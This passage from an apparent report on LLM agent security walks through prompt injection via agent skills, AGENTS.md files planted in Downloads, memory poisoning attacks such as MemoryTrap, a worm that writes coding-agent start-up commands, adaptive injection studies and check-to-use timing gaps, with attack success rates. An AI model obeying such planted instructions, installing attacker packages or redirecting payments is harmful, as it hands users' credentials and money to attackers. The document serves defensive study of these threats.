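2. When a user's request matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions.
3. The agent runs any code that the instructions call for.

If the employee asks for the VAT on March's orders, the request matches the skill's description, so the skill's instructions enter the context. One instruction might be a command to run a script, with blanks for the country and the invoice number. The agent fills the blanks from the employee's request or from the invoices, and the harness runs the command with the employee's access rights.

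Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* that only 44.3% of skills on ClawHub, the largest public skill marketplace, contain code. The rest are pure text, but they can still change what an agent does.

### Both software and prompt

Written instructions act on a model much as code acts on a computer. If the model complies, a sentence telling the agent to upload the firm's invoices has the same result as a script that uploads them.

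Skills are part of the software supply chain, because users get them from other people, trust them and receive updates to them. They are also a route for prompt injection, because their text goes straight into the context. A well-trained model has some reason to distrust an instruction injected through a web page, because it arrives as tool output. The model has less reason to distrust a skill's instructions, because they arrive as guidance the user chose to install and the skill would be useless if the agent ignored them.

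Attackers have adapted methods from malicious packages and phishing to agent skills. Guo and colleagues found a skill called math-calculator that contained almost the same code as a malicious PyPI package, with a new address for the attacker's server. Another skill, google-workspace, used a method from phishing emails, in which attackers tell employees to install an urgent update. Its list of prerequisites included an instruction for the agent to download and run a program.

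### Flaws in honest skills

Most people who write skills mean no harm, but an attacker may be able to exploit their mistakes. Li and colleagues looked for such mistakes in all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March 2026. They assumed the attacker couldn't alter the skill or the marketplace and controlled only something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

Scanners screened every skill. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases that the four main scanners flagged, and a second checked samples. The team also attacked 40 of the flagged cases in a sandbox.

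| What the scanner looked for | Skills it flagged | Skills that reviewers confirmed | Attacks that worked in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| A package version with a known flaw | 1,555 | 47 in which the agent's input reaches the flaw | 0 of 14 |
| Code in the skill itself that can run its input as a command | 848 | 315 | 21 of 22 |
| A password or key printed where the model can read it | 433 | 22 | 3 of 4 |

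The 1,555 skills in the first row are 49.6% of those whose dependencies the scanner could resolve to exact versions, but only 3.2% of ClawHub, since most skills declare no dependencies. Of the 1,555, 78.3% relied on a version whose flaw was already public when the author published the skill. In npm, by contrast, flaws are usually discovered after a package is in use. The skills' flaws had typically been public for almost two years, and a patched version nearly always existed. The 78.3% includes some cases where the scanner had to pick a version because the author hadn't named one. Counting only versions that authors specified exactly lowers the share to 57.1%.

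A known flaw helps an attacker only if the attacker's text can reach the faulty function. Li and colleagues found such a path in 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. In about three quarters of the skill-flaw pairs, the skill never loads the faulty package when it runs. Only five of the 47 skills had a flaw of a type that matters much for an agent, such as one that lets an attacker run code. Many of the rest had flaws that could only make a program crash or hang.

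Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but much more dangerous. One skill for reading e-books sends excerpts from a book to a model, prompts it to write a small program that finds the chapters, and then runs that program. Someone who hides an instruction in the book can influence what the program does.

Six months later, 43% of skills on ClawHub had a new version, as did 55% of those with vulnerable dependencies. But authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable package in only 1.7% of the cases the researchers could recheck. If the purchasing firm reviews its VAT skill once and accepts every update, it has a fair chance of running an unreviewed version within six months, and the updates are unlikely to have fixed the old flaws.

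### What happened when an agent used the skills

Li and colleagues then gave 200 skills with flagged code to a live agent and planted attack text in the outside content it had to process. The agent ran the attacker's code in the tests of 97 skills (48.5%). In 95 of those cases, the code ran before the skill started.

The cause was the shell, the program that interprets command lines. A shell can treat part of a line as a separate command and run that part first. The agent copied the attacker's text into the command line where something like a city name belonged, and the shell ran it. This happened whether or not the skill was flawed, and reviewers had cleared the code of 56 of the 97 skills.

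To confirm this, the researchers repeated the 97 attacks twice. With the shell in place, 92 worked again. When they replaced the shell with a tool that passes inputs to the skill as plain text, only 10 worked, and all 10 used flaws that the reviewers had confirmed. The attacker therefore exploited a flaw in the skill itself in 10 of the 200 skills, or 5.0%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because missing software stopped the attack in another 18.

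A scan can thus raise more than a thousand alarms about flaws that an attacker can't reach and miss the path that most attacks took. The VAT skill could pass a perfect code review and still be dangerous in a harness that sends the skill's commands to a shell. Fixing the VAT skill wouldn't stop this attack and would protect only that skill, whereas changing the harness would protect every skill.

The 48.5% exploitation rate is a poor guide to how vulnerable today's agents are. The test used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, and counted a skill as exploited if any of several attempts succeeded. In a smaller trial, the larger GPT-4o refused text that was recognisably code. The drop from 92 successes to 10 is more likely to hold for other agents, because it came from changing the harness and not the model.

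### Why malicious skills are hard to recognise

Li and colleagues left out skills whose authors intend harm. Guo and colleagues built MalSkillBench to measure how well scanners detect such skills. It has 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from public sources and generated 3,214 with an automated process, which kept a skill only if a real coding agent carried out its harmful action in a sandbox. The other 27 were existing test samples.

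They generated so many because the skills from public sources were too alike. Two accounts had produced 81% of these public skills, and 86.3% used the same trick, a fake prerequisite for the agent to install. A scanner can do well on such a collection by recognising one campaign. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus products, ranked first when Guo and colleagues scored the scanners only on these skills, but near the bottom on the full benchmark. The share of malicious skills it caught differed by 66 percentage points between the two tests.

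The best scanner designed for skills caught 98.4% of the attacks that used malicious code, but did far worse on attacks that used malicious instructions. But when the researchers tested their generated skills, only 75.8% of the instruction attacks worked, compared with 94.5% of the code attacks.

Malicious instructions are hard for a scanner to detect because their wording often doesn't show the author's intent. For example, a VAT skill's instruction to send invoices to a particular address is legitimate if the tax office owns the address but an attack if a thief does. To tell the difference, a reviewer has to know what the skill is for, who owns the address and what the scripts do with the files. According to Guo and colleagues, scanners for software packages and detectors for prompt injection each cover only half of a skill, and combining their verdicts doesn't help because neither examines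 how the text and the code work together.

Code can be ambiguous too. Two experienced reviewers in the ClawHub study independently judged the 848 skills with flagged code and agreed only moderately after allowing for chance. They mostly disagreed about whether a value came from the agent or from the person who set up the system.

Stricter scanners raise false alarms. Some of the tools that Guo and colleagues borrowed from other fields caught many malicious skills but also flagged harmless ones. The worst flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills, so an approval process built on it would reject almost everything. Scanners can also flag security warnings as threats. In the ClawHub study, one search pattern for instructions that expose secrets produced 2,232 matches, mostly security advice and placeholder text. The researchers checked 93 matches across this pattern and two others and found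 no real risks.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a marketplace, where few skills are malicious, than in a benchmark where half are. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk, which confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 ClawHub skills, or 1.9%. At that rate, 10,000 skills would include about 191 malicious ones. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would catch about 172 of them and miss 19. It would also flag about 490 harmless skills, so roughly three out of four alarms would be false.

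### A reviewed skill that points somewhere else

Suppose an engineer at the purchasing firm reads every file in the VAT skill and finds nothing wrong. The files include an instruction to fetch the current refund rules from the author's website and follow them. On day 9 the page lists tax rates. On day 20 the author, or a stranger who bought the domain after it expired, changes the page to instruct the agent to send the refund to a different account. The skill's files haven't changed, so their hashes still match, but the agent is now following instructions that nobody reviewed.

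The remote content can also be code. Li and colleagues confirmed that 445 ClawHub skills contain an instruction to download a script from the web and run it in one step. Legitimate software often uses this kind of installer, so the instruction is not a sign of malice. But the script isn't in the skill's folder, so a review of the folder can't cover it, and whoever controls the address can replace the script at any time.

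Mozilla's 0DIN team showed in June 2026 how an attack can get past a review by keeping its harmful code elsewhere, though the test used a software project rather than a skill. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, the project contained no obvious malicious code, but Claude Code fetched and ran the harmful part during routine set-up, which gave the testers remote control of the machine.

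A skill can also refer to a package that doesn't exist yet. The security company Aikido found skills with instructions to run a package called react-codeshift, a name that a language model had made up (Aikido's *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*). A reviewer would have had no package code to inspect, and anyone could have registered the name later and chosen what code those agents would run.

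### Dead references in companies' llms.txt files

Large companies have made the same mistake in their llms.txt files, which often include installation commands if the company makes software. Researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, checked these files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and big technology firms. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* that 120 of the files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. Some of the names were misspelled, and others belonged to packages that had moved or disappeared, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*.

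The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted their server when someone ran them. The first contact came after four minutes, and one from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour. A few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and these included Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research. Tom's Hardware reports that in one case someone had already claimed such a name and used it for real malware.

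No attacker had changed the companies' files, so even an agent that detected every malicious instruction would have found nothing suspicious in them.

It is unclear how often agents encounter this problem. The researchers' count of a few dozen doesn't show how many agents read the files and installed nothing. A study of 137,210 domains by the company Ahrefs, cited on Common Crawl's blog, found that 97% of llms.txt files were never requested. Documentation for popular developer tools is probably among the small share that agents do read, and it is also where installation commands are most common.

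### An AGENTS.md file in the downloads folder

AGENTS.md is a text file in a software project's main folder that tells coding agents how to work there. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) describes how the file began with OpenAI's Codex and spread to Cursor, GitHub Copilot's coding agent and others without anyone requiring it. Claude Code prefers its own version, CLAUDE.md, but since September it has read AGENTS.md when there is no CLAUDE.md, according to *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026). An agent automatically reads the instruction file in its starting folder and treats the contents as directions for its work, whereas it has to visit a website to find an llms.txt file.

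Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 22, 2026) describes an attack that used this behaviour. The company's software stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious, before any of the package's code ran. The agent was following an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where it had started its session. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and, near the end, listed the installation as a set-up step to complete before the user's task.

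Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. Forever showed that a web page could have put it there, since a page can save a file under a name it specifies without asking the user. Operating systems make people approve a downloaded program before it runs, but they have no such check for text files, which used to be harmless. If someone later starts a coding agent in that folder, the agent reads the file and may follow its instructions.

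*A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads* (rulestack, 2026) reports that in Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts and Claude Code in about half. The conditions for the attack also seem common. About half of Forever's customers had run a coding agent in Downloads, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there.

Cornelißen points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report is also advertising. He adds that nobody has independently checked the numbers. Companies that pay for such monitoring probably use agents more than most. The tests show that a website could plant such a file and that popular agents would often follow its instructions, but there is only one known case, and the file in that case may have arrived some other way.

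Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because these agents are supposed to follow AGENTS.md. That seems too pessimistic. A harness could ignore instruction files in Downloads, or show the user any new one before the agent follows it. Many users would click through this notice, but in this case nobody at the company knew the file existed, so even a brief notice might have helped.

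Deleting such a file may not be enough, because Forever found that the file made the agent rewrite its own configuration.

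## Changes that end with the session and changes that last

Where a planted instruction ends up determines how long it affects an agent and what a later audit can find. If the instruction leads the agent to rewrite its own configuration, the change remains even after someone deletes the file the instruction came from. Other planted instructions lose their effect as soon as the agent starts its next task.

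### Three durations

Some changes end when the harness clears the context. If the purchasing agent reads the toner page with the hidden licence paragraph, it may pay the 4-euro fee. The firm then loses 4 euros, but the harness discards the context, and the next morning the agent is the same as it was on day 0.

A change lasts longer if it reaches the agent's memory or settings. Suppose the hidden paragraph also leads the agent to write in its memory file that every toner order needs this licence. The agent may then pay the fee on each order, even after the fraudster has taken the page down. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misstates where a user wants invoice copies sent. An agent fooled by this email leaks one invoice, and if it has memory, it may leak every later one too.

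A change can also spread to other agents or projects. The purchasing agent might copy the licence rule into the firm's shared buying guide, where a bookkeeping agent reads it and approves the fees. The bookkeeping agent has never seen the toner page, only the guide that the firm's own purchasing agent edited.

### How a past influence comes back

| Store | When its content returns | How far it reaches |
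|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | When the harness loads it, or finds an entry that seems relevant | Usually one user's later sessions |
| Project instruction file, such as AGENTS.md | When an agent starts work in that folder | Everyone with a copy of the project |
| Start-up command in an agent's settings | When a session starts | One project, or all of a user's projects |
| Shared document | When a task leads an agent to open it | Every person and agent with access |

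To give an agent long-term memory, the model or a separate program saves notes during or after a session on what seems useful. In a later session, the harness retrieves some of those notes and adds them to the context. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve these notes without checking where they came from. Text saved from a web page can therefore appear in a later session as a fact about the user.

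An instruction file returns in full each time, while a shared document returns only when somebody needs it, which may be months later.

The harness runs start-up commands, so they don't depend on the model. Developers use them to load credentials or check tool versions, according to Tenable. A University of Maryland course explains that in Claude Code, a settings file in the project folder applies to that project, while one in the user's home folder applies to every project. Once the user has trusted a folder, Claude Code runs its start-up commands without asking again, according to *Miasma Worm* (2026).

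### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning means placing false or harmful content in an agent's long-term memory. Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco demonstrated it on Claude Code in an attack they call MemoryTrap. The user asks Claude Code to set up a software project, Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user agrees. One package has an install script that overwrites the memory files of all the user's projects. The script also changes the user's global settings so that a command runs before every prompt and adds its output to the context.

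In the version that Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, where they carried high authority. The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. They then planted bad security advice. When asked where to store a secret key, Claude Code recommended a source file that the whole team would share and gave no warning.

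Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it fully trusts the user and any script running as the user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. This position is partly reasonable, since a script with this much access could also have stolen the key directly. Cisco's demonstration shows that a poisoned memory can thoroughly redirect an agent, but the attacker had to run code to plant it.

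Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested a weaker attacker, who controls only a document that the user gives to an assistant. They created 700 combinations by pairing documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user, and tried them on six models. In tests where the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.4 stored false memories meant to change its later actions in 97% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 6.5%.

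The researchers then put 400 false memories among harmless ones and started new conversations without the original document. When the user's request was related to a false memory, the harness retrieved that memory 90% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of memory. Once the memory was in the context, the model acted on it in 42% to 89% of cases. For unrelated requests, the harness retrieved it 3% to 18% of the time, and models acted on it in at most 17% of cases.

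Some attacks use a document to plant a false memory that changes an agent's later actions. In tests on six models, both steps worked in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was related to the memory, and in 0% to 5% when it was unrelated. These models are no longer the leading ones, so the exact rates are dated. The gap between related and unrelated requests appeared in all six, and it probably matters more for audits, because a false memory about toner, for example, may have no effect until somebody orders toner.

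### The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign

Mini Shai-Hulud is a worm, malware that spreads by itself. It arrived in npm packages and wrote start-up commands into the settings of coding agents and editors.

The first wave began on April 29, 2026, with poisoned versions of four packages for SAP's business software. Wiz's *Supply Chain Campaign Targets SAP npm Packages with Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes an install script that collected passwords, cloud keys and publishing tokens. A day later the same malware turned up in intercom-client on npm and in lightning on PyPI. Wiz attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group called TeamPCP.

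According to Wiz, the malware in this wave altered settings as a fallback. If it was running in an automated build and found the build's own token but no personal one, it tried to add five files to the project's repository. One made Claude Code run the malware at the start of every session, and another made the editor VS Code run it whenever someone opened the folder. The other three were copies of the malware and its downloader. OpenSourceMalware reports that the worm went through every repository the victim's account could access and wrote its editor file into as many as fifty branches of each. The two accounts conflict on how often the malware altered projects, but in both, an altered project could infect people who had never installed the package.

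The second wave hit TanStack, a popular family of libraries for building web applications, on May 11. The attackers planted files in a build cache that the release job later loaded, a method much like the one Khan had described for Cline. TanStack's *Postmortem* (Linsley, 2026) reports 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, all published between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Outside researchers reported the attack about 20 minutes later, but npm doesn't let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so people could still install the malicious versions for some hours.

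From there the worm used stolen credentials to publish infected versions of other packages that the victims maintained. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, lists infected packages from UiPath, Mistral AI and many smaller publishers. The infected TanStack packages carried valid certificates of origin because the attackers had published them through the project's real release process.

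On a developer's computer, this version added the same two start-up commands for Claude Code and VS Code. It also installed a background service that survived a reboot and kept watching for GitHub tokens. If a developer replaced the infected package with a clean one, the malware would still run the next time they opened Claude Code in the project. Kurmi therefore lists removing the start-up commands and the service as a separate step from replacing the packages.

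A third wave on May 19 reached 323 packages through AntV, a family of charting libraries, according to Hive Security. It used the same two kinds of start-up command.

None of these reports describes Claude Code answering requests differently. The worm used the agent to restart itself, and its target was credentials. Still, it changed the agent's configuration, and MemoryTrap shows that a command in the same settings file can also give the model instructions.

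The worm's successors relied more on spreading from project to project. Fogel (2026), of Pillar Security, describes a June version called Hades that used one stolen token to add agent and editor settings to every repository the victim could modify. It reached 73 Microsoft repositories that month. Opening a copy of an infected project in one of four coding tools was enough to start the malware. The attackers could not use start-up commands in Cursor, so in a related attack they added a project rule telling the agent to run the malware (*Miasma Worm*). Unlike a start-up command, the rule worked only if the model followed it.

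### What a second audit would find

Suppose the purchasing firm repeats its audit on day 14. If the toner page caused only a momentary change, the audit may correctly find nothing, because the agent's configuration is the same as before. The remaining evidence is a 4-euro payment in the firm's records and perhaps a saved copy of the context. The agent might well pay again if it reread the page, but the invoice test doesn't cover that case.

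If the agent stored the licence rule, the result depends on which copy of the agent the firm tests. A clean copy, meaning a new installation with an empty memory, would pass because it lacks the rule, even though it has the same model, harness, instructions and tools as the deployed agent. Testers have a good reason to prefer a clean copy, because earlier runs can't affect the results. But to find the false rule, the firm has to test the deployed agent's memory and settings, ideally by copying them to an isolated machine. Testing the deployed agent directly would add the test invoices to its memory and run any malicious start-up command on the firm's network.

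Even a test with the agent's real memory can miss a false entry. Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that invoices for paper and furniture would rarely make the agent retrieve a rule about toner. The firm would have to include requests like the ones the agent has handled since day 0, because its stored notes cover those subjects.

Rerunning the invoices wouldn't expose a stolen key or a worm like Mini Shai-Hulud. Comparing the settings files with their day-0 versions should reveal the worm's new start-up command, because these files seldom change. The same comparison is much less useful for memory, where a false note would be one of many differences.

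The first audit can also miss a planted instruction that takes effect in later tasks. Testers usually record whether an agent obeys the instruction in the session where it reads it. Yang and colleagues planted one instruction in a tool's output and also tracked the tasks that followed, using GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems. They had another model refine the planted text until it worked well. With a memory system called Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's goal immediately in 4.3% of runs and in at least one later task in 30.1%. A tester who reset the agent after each attempt would have seen only the 4.3%.

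A change is hardest to trace once it has passed to other agents. The firm could audit the purchasing agent's memory, find it clean and miss the rule in the shared buying guide. An auditor of the bookkeeping agent might read the guide and see nothing wrong, because the rule looks like company policy. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), an interview with Habler, describes one poisoned memory spreading to other users and to the helper agents an agent starts.

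### Whether clearing the memory is enough

Clearing the memory works if the false content is stored only there. The purchasing agent would then lose the licence rule and stop paying the fee.

Wiping the agent's memory to remove one attack could make another easier, because the agent would forget everything else as well. Its notes on past orders include the account it last paid for each supplier, and checking against that account is one of the few ways to notice that the lookup tool has returned a fraudster's account number.

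Deleting only the bad entries would avoid that problem, but they are hard to find. Memory systems summarise and rewrite what they store, so a search for the original wording may turn up nothing, as *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes. An agent that acts on a false memory may also save a record of having done so, and that record can support the same false belief later. In Yang and colleagues' tests with refined text, such records were present in 37% to 63% of the sessions in which any poisoned memory came back, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entry would have left them in place.

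A full memory gives some protection by itself, since the agent may retrieve other entries instead of the false one. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the attack affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with one of the five systems. But even a low rate per task adds up over a run. With a system called Memora, the agent still did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task in 45% of runs.

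Clearing memory also leaves the other stores untouched. In MemoryTrap, the altered global settings would survive. The install script had also added a line to the user's command-line configuration that turned the memory feature back on if the user had disabled it. A project file can return with the next copy of the repository, and the agent may read the same web page or shared document again.

Resetting an agent cannot recover stolen credentials. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) shows how hard it is to replace them all. The Mini Shai-Hulud worm ran on the company's build machines within about a minute of the first poisoned TanStack release. Grafana Labs replaced the credentials it believed the worm had taken, but missed one. Three days later, attackers used it to start copying the company's code repositories, then demanded a ransom,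 which the company refused to pay. Grafana Labs scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 GitHub applications and froze non-critical code changes for about a week. It found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems.

Kurmi warns that cancelling a certain token that the worm creates can trigger a routine that wipes the owner's computer, so victims should isolate the machine and copy its disk before cancelling the token.

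A firm that has kept dated copies of its agent's memory and settings can restore the last good copy and lose only the notes made since. To identify that copy, it has to work out when the false entry arrived, which may be long before anyone noticed a wrong payment.

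## The argument that a passed audit may not hold

By day 7, a toner page, a new package version or a false note in memory could have the purchasing agent paying a fraudster, even if nobody made a mistake in the day-0 audit. The argument that a passed audit may say little about the agent a week later has five premises:

1. An audit covers one configuration, on inputs that the auditor chose.
2. The agent's behaviour also depends on parts and content that other people control.
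3. Those parts and that content can change without notice.
4. An attacker can choose what changes and when.
5. Nothing rechecks the parts and content before the agent relies on them.

If all five premises hold, the agent may later do harm that the audit gave no reason to expect. The argument shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. Few people would dispute the second premise for an agent that reads the web, but the fifth is already false for some agents.

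### Premise 1: one configuration, chosen inputs

An auditor can object that a good audit includes hostile inputs, some of them from testers who adapt to the agent. Such testing can be strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a hypothetical attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a particular model, the odds that the model is unsafe drop to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to shift the odds as far when distinguishing a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000.

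The campaign is only this informative if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. If it breaks nearly every model, safe or unsafe, an occasional failure is almost no evidence that a model is safe. Kaur therefore wants developers to test each campaign on a model they know is vulnerable and report how often it succeeds, which almost none do.

Resisting hostile inputs written in advance is much weaker evidence of security than resisting attacks adapted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested a defence called MetaSecAlign, which had let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap, with adaptive attacks succeeding up to 50% of the time against defences that had looked strong. It ran those attacks on 40 cases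 chosen for being vulnerable, so the rate over all cases would be lower.

The failure of an adaptive attack doesn't always show that an agent is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to resist injections, used an attack program that learns from its own successes. Against most of the models and defences tested, the program never succeeded, so it couldn't improve. The paper does not count this as robustness and claims only that its method resists fixed attacks.

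The objection is partly right. Better hostile inputs make a passed audit much more informative, but the audit still covers only one configuration. If the auditors attacked the agent while it was using a legitimate supplier lookup tool, they didn't learn how it behaves with a malicious one.

### Premise 2: parts and content that others control

One objection is that it hardly matters who writes the planted text if the model ignores it, and there is good evidence for this. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude follow the planted instructions in fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public contest for human attackers.

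Kurakin and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, then tested whether a better attacker would change the results. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to make the agent take a harmless action unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading while booking a tutor. Sixteen copies of an attacking model used shared notes to revise the planted text, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

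Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario through 150 attempts when attacked by any of three weaker Gemini models. When attacked by a copy of itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios through 150 attempts and in 66% through all 320. A firm that had tested Argon with one of the weaker attackers would have recorded a perfect score and had no warning that a stronger attacker could succeed.

These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had turned off the defences that normally surround the Gemini models, and a model has less reason to refuse a harmless action than a theft. The attacker also received a score after every attempt, which the toner fraudster would not get from the purchasing firm. In a smaller test, the older Gemini 3.6 Flash had its surrounding defences turned on, and an adaptive attacker still succeeded in six of 80 scenarios from an existing benchmark within 25 attempts.

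A robust model also protects only against text that tries to influence it. The objection therefore holds well for the crude instructions that make up most of what scans find on the web, less well for attacks by a capable attacker, and not at all for stolen credentials or false data from a source the agent is supposed to trust.

### Premise 3: change without notice

A firm can prevent some changes by pinning versions. For example, installing from a lock file made before the attack would have kept out the poisoned Mastra packages. The firm can also pin the harness, skills whose files are all stored locally, and its own instructions.

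It doesn't work for parts that run on other people's computers, because the firm can fix only their names and addresses.

Fixing an agent's memory can also preserve information that has become false. Suppose the memory file lists a supplier's bank account, and the supplier then legitimately changes banks. The file is identical to the one the firm audited, but the agent sends the payment to the old account. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026), a paper on agents that reuse what they learned on earlier tasks, concludes that only checking the live environment at the moment of use can establish whether a memory is still valid. Since these checks take time and money, the agent has to decide each time whether to trust the memory, verify it or solve the task from scratch.

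Fixed versions make the premise false for most of the software the firm installs, but it still holds for remote tools, web pages and hosted models.

### Premise 4: an attacker chooses the change and its timing

Most components never become malicious, and many firms act on this objection when they accept updates without reading them. The available counts support the objection. A study of 1,899 MCP servers found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them, so roughly 1,800 showed no sign of it. Snyk confirmed malicious payloads in 1.9% of the skills it checked. Neither figure measures the chance that a harmless component will become malicious later, but confirmed cases are rare.

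Most changes are also harmless. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested rules for blocking an agent's action when something has changed since the agent last looked. They scripted 16 kinds of database operation and, just before each action took effect, made either a change that mattered or one that didn't. A rule that blocked the action after any change stopped 100% of the actions that were still safe. One that blocked it only if the record in question had a new version stopped 80% of them, and one that rechecked the conditions for safety stopped none.

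None of the three rules let an unsafe action through when the conditions covered the danger. When the researchers added five dangers that the conditions didn't mention, all five got past the rule that rechecked only the conditions. The purchasing agent, for example, should stop a payment if a supplier's account number has changed, but not if only the phone number has. Under that rule, it would stop the payment only if somebody had thought to include the account number in the conditions.

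A low rate of compromise is less reassuring for an agent with many components. If, for illustration, an agent depends on 400 packages and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 4%. Attackers also prefer packages with many users, and they can wait until a check is over, as the Mastra attackers did by releasing a clean package first.

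The objection is right about most components in most weeks. It refutes the claim that a month-old audit is probably wrong, and it gives a company good reason not to halt its agent at every update. But it doesn't show that the audit still holds, because a component that has been poisoned may also have had a clean record until somebody changed it.

### Premise 5: nothing rechecks before use

This premise does not hold for every agent, because some are protected by checks close to the moment of use. Cursor asks for approval again when an MCP configuration changes, npm can compare a package's hash with the one in the lock file, and the purchasing agent's harness compares every payment with the 200-euro limit.

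Each also covers only one thing. The payment limit doesn't depend on who receives the money, and a matching hash for the invoice reader doesn't show whether the lookup has changed. Across 39 papers on the security of coding agents, Rashidi identifies four recurring design faults. One is that "authorization is checked once and trusted forever". This fault appears in permissions that outlast the task they were for, in tools that a harness registers once and then keeps calling, and in files that change after an agent has read them.

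Of the five premises, a firm can most easily make this one false for its own agent. If it adds a check just before use, the argument no longer applies to whatever that check covers.

### The gap between check and use

The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between checking something and relying on it, during which it can change. Programmers have known about this problem for decades in operating systems, where an attacker can swap a file after a program verifies it but before the program opens it.

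*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies the gap between two of an agent's tool calls. The purchasing agent might check an invoice file with one call and pay the account named in it with the next. Someone who replaces the file between the two calls can direct the payment to their own account.

The researchers started with the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office work. They removed the injection tasks and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They then read the model solution for each task and labelled 56 as open to the problem, because an early call reads something and a later one assumes that it hasn't changed. No attacker took part, so the 56 tasks are opportunities for attack, not successful attacks.

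Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures with GPT-4o, now an old model:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky sequences lowered the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watched for risky pairs of tools caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the model solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
- Merging two calls into one cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

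Together, the measures lowered the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. These percentages can't be compared with the 56 labels, which describe the benchmark's model solutions rather than what the agent did. With 66 tasks, the improvement amounts to about three runs and could be partly luck, so the shorter gap is the clearer result.

Agents that operate a browser have the same problem, because a page can change in the several seconds between when they read it and when they click. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost at most $600. The page showed $500 when the agent read it and $700 by the time it clicked "buy". In other cases, an item sold out, or an advertisement moved under the spot where the agent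 was about to click. Every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that click on a named page element often handled layout changes, but naming the right button didn't help when the price beside it had changed.

None of these pages contained an instruction to the agent, so a model that ignores planted text would have no advantage. Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to check for changes immediately before each action and stop if there are any. This shrinks the gap from seconds to about a tenth of a second.

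A firm that audits its agent every three months has the same kind of gap, but about 4.6 million times as long as the 1.70 seconds that Lilienthal and Hong measured. To exploit a gap of two seconds, an attacker has to know when the agent will act and be ready to change the right thing at that moment. An attacker with three months can take over a maintainer's account, publish a clean version, watch for the next scan and change the code afterwards, without knowing that the firm exists.

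The short gap recurs every time the agent makes two dependent calls, so it offers far more opportunities, but it is also simpler to fix because a programmer can merge a check and a payment into one operation. The firm can't run a two-week audit with every payment. It can only repeat part of the audit at the moment of use, and it has to decide which part.

### Evidence decay and two other reasons for failure

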